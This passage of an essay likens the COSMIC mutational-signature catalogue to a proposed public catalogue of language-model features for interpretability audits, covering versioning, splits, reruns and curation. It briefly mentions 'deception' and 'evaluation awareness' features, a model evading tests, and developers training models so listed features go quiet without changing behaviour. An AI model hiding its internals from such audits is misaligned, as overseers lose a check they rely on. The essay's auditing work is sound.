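Even careful users lose track of versions. Rustad and colleagues call their newer list version 3.1 and count 49 signatures in it, but COSMIC lists 49 for version 3 and 54 for version 3.1. The discrepancy probably made no difference here, because they used only eight signatures.

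### One list or a list for each organ

Geneticists disagree about whether a single set of profiles should serve every cancer. Degasperi and colleagues extracted signatures separately from each of 21 organs and got 192 substitution signatures, between 3 and 15 per organ. They grouped similar ones and averaged each group to get a reference signature. They consider the average a mathematical convenience that may not describe any real tissue well. The organs' versions of signature 2 were nearly identical, but their versions of signature 17 varied considerably. If an analyst fits an average that differs from what the tissue contains, the error spreads to the other exposures, as it did with the contaminated A.

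One argument for a single list is that pooling tumours from many organs makes overlapping signatures easier to separate. Alexandrov and colleagues credit the size of their pooled collection with letting them do this, and a single organ may never supply enough tumours. Some of the organ profiles do look like unseparated mixtures. Degasperi and colleagues could rebuild one uterine signature, with a similarity of 0.95, by combining two breast signatures that resemble signatures 3 and 8. A supporter of a single list would say that this uterine signature is a mixture of two known signatures that the software failed to separate.

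Degasperi and colleagues tested their view on a second collection of 3,096 metastatic cancers, grouped by the organ where they began. In 14 of 15 organs, the signatures from this collection resembled those from the same organ in the first collection more than those from any other organ, although the match was statistically clear in only eight. They doubt that a shortage of data explains the variation. Cervical cancers, for instance, kept yielding a blend of signatures 2 and 13 despite having plenty of mutations.

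This shows that the organ profiles are reproducible, but a profile could still be a blend of more than one process, as with the smokers who all use one brand. The blend may still work better for measuring exposures in a cervical cancer.

The two sides can share results through a conversion table. Degasperi and colleagues fit the organ's own signatures, then use the table to express the exposures in terms of reference signatures. The uterine signature is named Uterus_3_8 because its mutations are divided between reference signatures 3 and 8. If the table divided them 60 to 40, a tumour with 1,000 mutations from Uterus_3_8 would have 600 assigned to signature 3 and 400 to signature 8.

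A feature catalogue would face the same choice between shared entries and entries for each family of models, and this solution suits it well. An auditor could describe a Qwen model with a dictionary trained on Qwen models, which reconstructs its activations better, and convert the results to shared entries only when comparing it with a Llama model. The conversion table would have to record how well each conversion works, since a few will be as loose as the one for signature 17.

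### Rare entries and a list that still works

The version 2 list included signature 23, which researchers had found in a single liver cancer. An entry like that helps very few patients, and the software may wrongly assign other patients' mutations to it. Medo and colleagues found that most fitting programs made larger errors when they replaced version 3 (67 signatures) with version 3.2 (78 signatures). Five programs performed well with the larger list, provided the tumours had many mutations.

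However, Medo and colleagues also found that a missing signature distorts the rest of the fit. They distrust the usual remedy, which is to keep a long list but fit only the signatures seen before in the type of cancer being analysed. For four of the eight cancer types they studied, the record of which signatures occur comes from fewer than 100 patients, so it will probably grow.

The largest recent addition to the list came early in 2026 from *Comprehensive repertoire of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures*, in which Everall, Tapinos and colleagues analysed 10,983 tumour samples from England's 100,000 Genomes Project. They report 134 signatures in five classes, 26 of them new to COSMIC. Nine of the 26 were new to science, but other groups had already published the other 17, which suggests that the reference list runs some way behind the literature.

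Everall and colleagues admitted a signature only if no mixture of the entries already on the list could reproduce it with a similarity above 0.8. They added the qualifying signatures one at a time, starting with the one least like anything on the list. The rule is sensible, but its result depends on the order in which signatures are discovered.

The toy signatures show why. Let C = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the average of A and B. If geneticists discover A and B first, they reject C, because an equal mix of the two reproduces it exactly. If they discover C first, A's similarity to it is 0.79, so they add A to the list. B's similarity to C is also 0.79, and mixing some of A into C makes the match worse, so they add B too. The list now has all three, and C is redundant even though every decision followed the rule.

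Many COSMIC entries are in a position similar to C's. Everall and colleagues examined 64 COSMIC signatures and found that other signatures in the catalogue could reproduce 42 of them with a similarity above 0.8. Many entries can therefore partly substitute for others, which is how leakage arises. This doesn't mean that two thirds of the list is superfluous, because the threshold is lenient enough to count SBS40b as a copy of the old SBS40. They conclude that the field needs a new way to build reference lists that people can update over time, particularly if hospitals are to use them routinely.

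### Extending a list statistically

BASCULE, the program of Buscaroli and colleagues, is one attempt. Unlike ordinary extraction, it puts the existing list into the model. In the notation used earlier, it looks for

C ≈ S_ref × E_ref + S_new × E_new

where C is the table of mutation counts. The reference profiles S_ref stay fixed, and the program estimates the new profiles S_new and both sets of exposures. It steers the new profiles towards mutation types that are scarce in the reference signatures, so that they describe what the list leaves unexplained. To choose how many there should be, it uses a score that rewards a better fit and penalises extra signatures. Finally, it drops any new signature that is a mixture of others.

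Buscaroli and colleagues tested the program on real tumours by giving it a deliberately short list and checking whether it could find the entries they had held back. Across 6,923 breast, lung and colorectal cancers, it proposed 42 signatures beyond those it was given. Of these, 28 matched COSMIC entries and seven matched signatures from the British study by Degasperi's group. One match was to a known sequencing artefact. The tumours were the same ones the British study had used, so the test shows only that two methods agree on one dataset.

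BASCULE can't solve the problem of C, though. It keeps the old profiles fixed, so it can reject a redundant new entry but can't detect that an old one has become redundant or should be split. Somebody still has to re-examine old entries from time to time, as the kidney study did with SBS40.

Wu and Che's residual dictionary does something similar for models, but it leaves the fit of the atlas unchanged. BASCULE adjusts the exposures of the old entries while it learns the new ones, so it can remove activity that an old entry had wrongly absorbed. That might be worth trying on models, where an atlas can absorb part of a hidden objective.

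### Who decides

COSMIC's experts decide what enters its list, working with the Wellcome Sanger Institute, Alexandrov's laboratory in California and a laboratory at University College London. They take signatures from one large collection of genomes and from selected papers, especially those that link a signature to a specific exposure. Experts can consider laboratory evidence that similarity scores don't include. But Alexandrov's laboratory also helps write SigProfiler, the software that extracted the current set. Medo and colleagues point out that anyone who relies on COSMIC's results inherits any bias in that single tool.

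Other groups have responded by publishing their own lists. Buscaroli and colleagues want the merging of these lists to rely more on explicit statistical rules, because it now takes a great deal of human judgement and tuning. A rule gives the same result whoever applies it, but the order problem shows that the result can still be poor.

Competing lists can also give the same signature different names. COSMIC's *SBS96* (2026) notes that the signature was called SBS141 in the British study. Everall and colleagues also describe an SBS96, found in a minority of kidney cancers, and count it as new to COSMIC. It appears to be the same signature, which COSMIC had already added in version 3.4. They had compared their results with version 3.3, and COSMIC updated the list after the journal received their paper in June 2023 and before it accepted the paper in December 2025. Authors who call a signature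 new should say which version of the list they compared it with.

### Causes without versions and rows out of order

COSMIC lets anyone download the profiles from every past release, but not the proposed causes. Rozen Lab (2026), whose software package distributes the profiles to programmers, has therefore stopped updating its table of causes and sends users to COSMIC's website instead. The website gives only the current explanation, so a doctor reading a colleague's report from 2018 has to find an archived page or an old paper to learn what cause COSMIC proposed for SBS30 at the time.

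This matters because people usually act on the cause. Signature 30 could have the same profile in two reports but be listed as unexplained in one and as a repair defect in the other.

The other lesson concerns the order of rows in the catalogue's files. From 29 May to 23 June 2026, COSMIC's downloads for indels, copy number and large rearrangements may have had their rows in an inconsistent order. The numbers were correct, but some programs identify mutation types by row position. In the toy example, swapping the first two rows turns A into B and B into A. An analyst using such a program would attribute 50 mutations to A and 100 to B, when the true numbers are 100 and 50, and the fit would still be perfect.

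COSMIC put a notice on its pages and asked users to download the files again. Software that looks up each row by name would have been safe. Looking up rows by name is even more important for latents, because a dictionary has tens of thousands of rows and no expert could spot a wrong one by eye.

### Public dictionaries for language models

Neuronpedia (2026) is the nearest thing to COSMIC for models. It is an open-source website where people can browse and steer the internals of more than 40 models, and it holds over five terabytes of activations, descriptions and related data. Users can search more than 50 million latents and other directions by the meaning of their descriptions, or run their own text through a model to see what activates. Each latent has a page with its own link, showing the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it promotes. In November 2026 the site added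 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its users.

Most of the dictionaries come from outside teams. Google DeepMind contributed Gemma Scope 2, a suite for its Gemma 3 models, and Alibaba contributed Qwen Scope. Independent researchers have added dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. One release focuses on misaligned persona features in open models.

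Neuronpedia already has the storage, search tools and permanent links, which are a large part of what a catalogue needs. To serve as a standard, it would also need entries that each cover a feature across dictionaries. Llama 3.1 8B has one set of SAEs from a team at Fudan University and another from the research group EleutherAI, each with its own numbering. If both contain a latent for flattery, the site has a separate page for each, and a third for the flattery latent in a Gemma model. Searching for "flattery" would probably find all three, but readers would have to work out for themselves whether they are the same feature.

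An acceptance record would be the other major addition. A user can inspect a latent and test it on live text, but the site gives a well-tested latent the same kind of page as an accidental one. That is unavoidable with 50 million latents, and the site doesn't claim to distinguish them. A catalogue could be built on top of the site, with perhaps a few hundred entries, each linking to the pages of the latents that represent it in different models.

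Model names cause problems too. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's front page displayed two different models as "Gemma-4-E2B", and only their identifiers showed that one was Gemma-4-E4B.

### Rules for identifiers, splits and retirement

An identifier should be a number that maintainers never reuse. It shouldn't contain the label, because the label is the part most likely to be wrong. Suppose F231 is labelled "evaluation awareness". If later tests show that it responds to exam questions of any kind, the maintainers can correct the label, and every audit that cited F231 will still refer to the same feature.

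An entry's number alone isn't enough to reproduce a result. COSMIC publishes each signature in several forms, one for each reference genome, because the three-base sequences in which mutations occur vary in frequency between genomes. An exact citation of a signature therefore includes its number, version and reference genome. A citation of a feature would include the entry number, the catalogue version, the model, and the encoder and decoder that connect the model to the catalogue. An audit might cite "F231, version 2.1, Qwen3-8B, second fit".

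Maintainers should also keep dated copies of the labels and the evidence, which COSMIC does only in part. An auditor in 2026 who treats F231 as harmless may be relying on a description that the maintainers withdraw in 2028. A reader needs the 2026 description to judge whether the audit was careless.

When an entry splits, adding letters to its name is a good convention, but the record should also include how well the parts reproduce the original, together and separately, as COSMIC does for SBS40. A feature catalogue needs this comparison for both directions and activations, because latents can agree on one and differ on the other. The record should also explain what the split achieved. SBS40b, for example, was worth separating because it tracks kidney cancer incidence. A wider dictionary can always divide F231 further, but an auditor gains little from having both F231a and F231b unless they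 differ in their effects on behaviour or in the models that use them.

A feature catalogue can hold both broad and narrow entries, so F231 could stay alongside its parts, provided that the fitting software never uses F231 and its parts at the same time. If it did, the same activity could be attributed to either F231 or its parts, as happens with C and the combination of A and B.

The maintainers should keep rejected entries on the list, as COSMIC does with its artefacts, and give the reason for each rejection. At each release, they should test every entry, old and new, against the rest of the list to catch cases like C.

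### Running old audits again

Suppose an audit in 2026 finds that a "deception" entry accounts for 2% of a model's activity on some test, and a 2027 audit of its successor finds 3%. If the maintainers revised the "secrecy" entry in between, the revision alone may explain the rise. The auditor can do what Rustad and colleagues did and refit the 2026 model with the 2027 catalogue, so that both results come from the same version. Fitting the 2027 model with the 2026 catalogue also helps, since a difference that appears under both versions is much less likely to come from the revision.

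Geneticists can do this easily because they need only 96 counts per tumour. A model's activations take up far more space, about 8 gigabytes per million tokens for a single layer, at 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number. Storing that much is affordable for an important audit, but the stored activations can't be used with the next version of the catalogue if it is built on a different layer.

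It is safer to keep the exact text, including everything the model wrote, and a working copy of the model, so that auditors can reproduce the activations. Running the same model over the saved transcript gives nearly the same activations as the first time, and the model doesn't have to generate the same answer again. Anyone can do this with an open model, but with a closed one it depends on the developer, who may have retired the model by then. A developer who wants outsiders to take an audit seriously could agree in advance to keep the audited version for a fixed number of years.

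Auditors need not repeat past audits in full after every release. Maintainers could choose a small set of models and transcripts, run them under the old and new versions each time, and publish how much each entry's exposure changed. An auditor could then keep an old result for F231 if its exposure had barely changed, but would need to recheck it if the exposure had doubled.

### Curators, closed models and the pace of releases

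The developers of the leading models know the most about those models' internals but have the least reason to publish entries that make their own products look bad. Neuronpedia has the infrastructure and a community of contributors. Its backers include Anthropic and several charitable funds, which needn't compromise it but should be disclosed to users. A government institute or university consortium would be more independent but would probably have less access. COSMIC's arrangement, in which several institutions share the work, seems the best model, except that the people who write the extraction software should not have the final say on which of its results to admit.

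Access is the harder problem, because the models on Neuronpedia's list have open weights, while the models that most need auditing are largely closed. A catalogue without any closed models would be like a list of mutational signatures compiled without patients from the largest hospitals.

Genomics has some experience of publishing results from private data. Patients' genomes are confidential, and the study by Everall and colleagues had to report to Genomics England's steering committee and a data "airlock" committee, but the signatures are public. Similarly, a developer could connect a closed model to a public dictionary on its own computers, as Ognev and colleagues did with small open models, and publish the exposures without releasing the weights. Outsiders would want some way to check the figures. An independent auditor could work inside the company, or the curators could supply new passages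 at short notice and see whether the reported activations fit what they know about the text.

The catalogue would also need more frequent updates than COSMIC, which has issued a new version about every 14 months since version 3, with gaps of 6 to 25 months. That is fast enough for tumours, because ultraviolet light causes the same pattern of mutations from year to year. But language models keep changing, and Neuronpedia already lists dictionaries for three generations of Gemma. If each new model had to wait for the next edition of the catalogue, it might be obsolete before anyone could audit it.

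Maintainers could avoid this by separating two kinds of release. They could connect a new model to the existing entries within days, because this changes nothing for anyone else. Adding, splitting or retiring entries affects every earlier audit, so making these changes once a year is probably often enough. Urgent entries, such as one for a newly discovered way of evading tests, could go out under provisional numbers, much as SBS111 did.

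Publishing the catalogue also gives developers a target to optimise against, since training could make the listed features less active without changing the behaviour. Keeping some of the test passages private would help, but the entries have to be public for auditors in different organisations to mean the same thing by F231.
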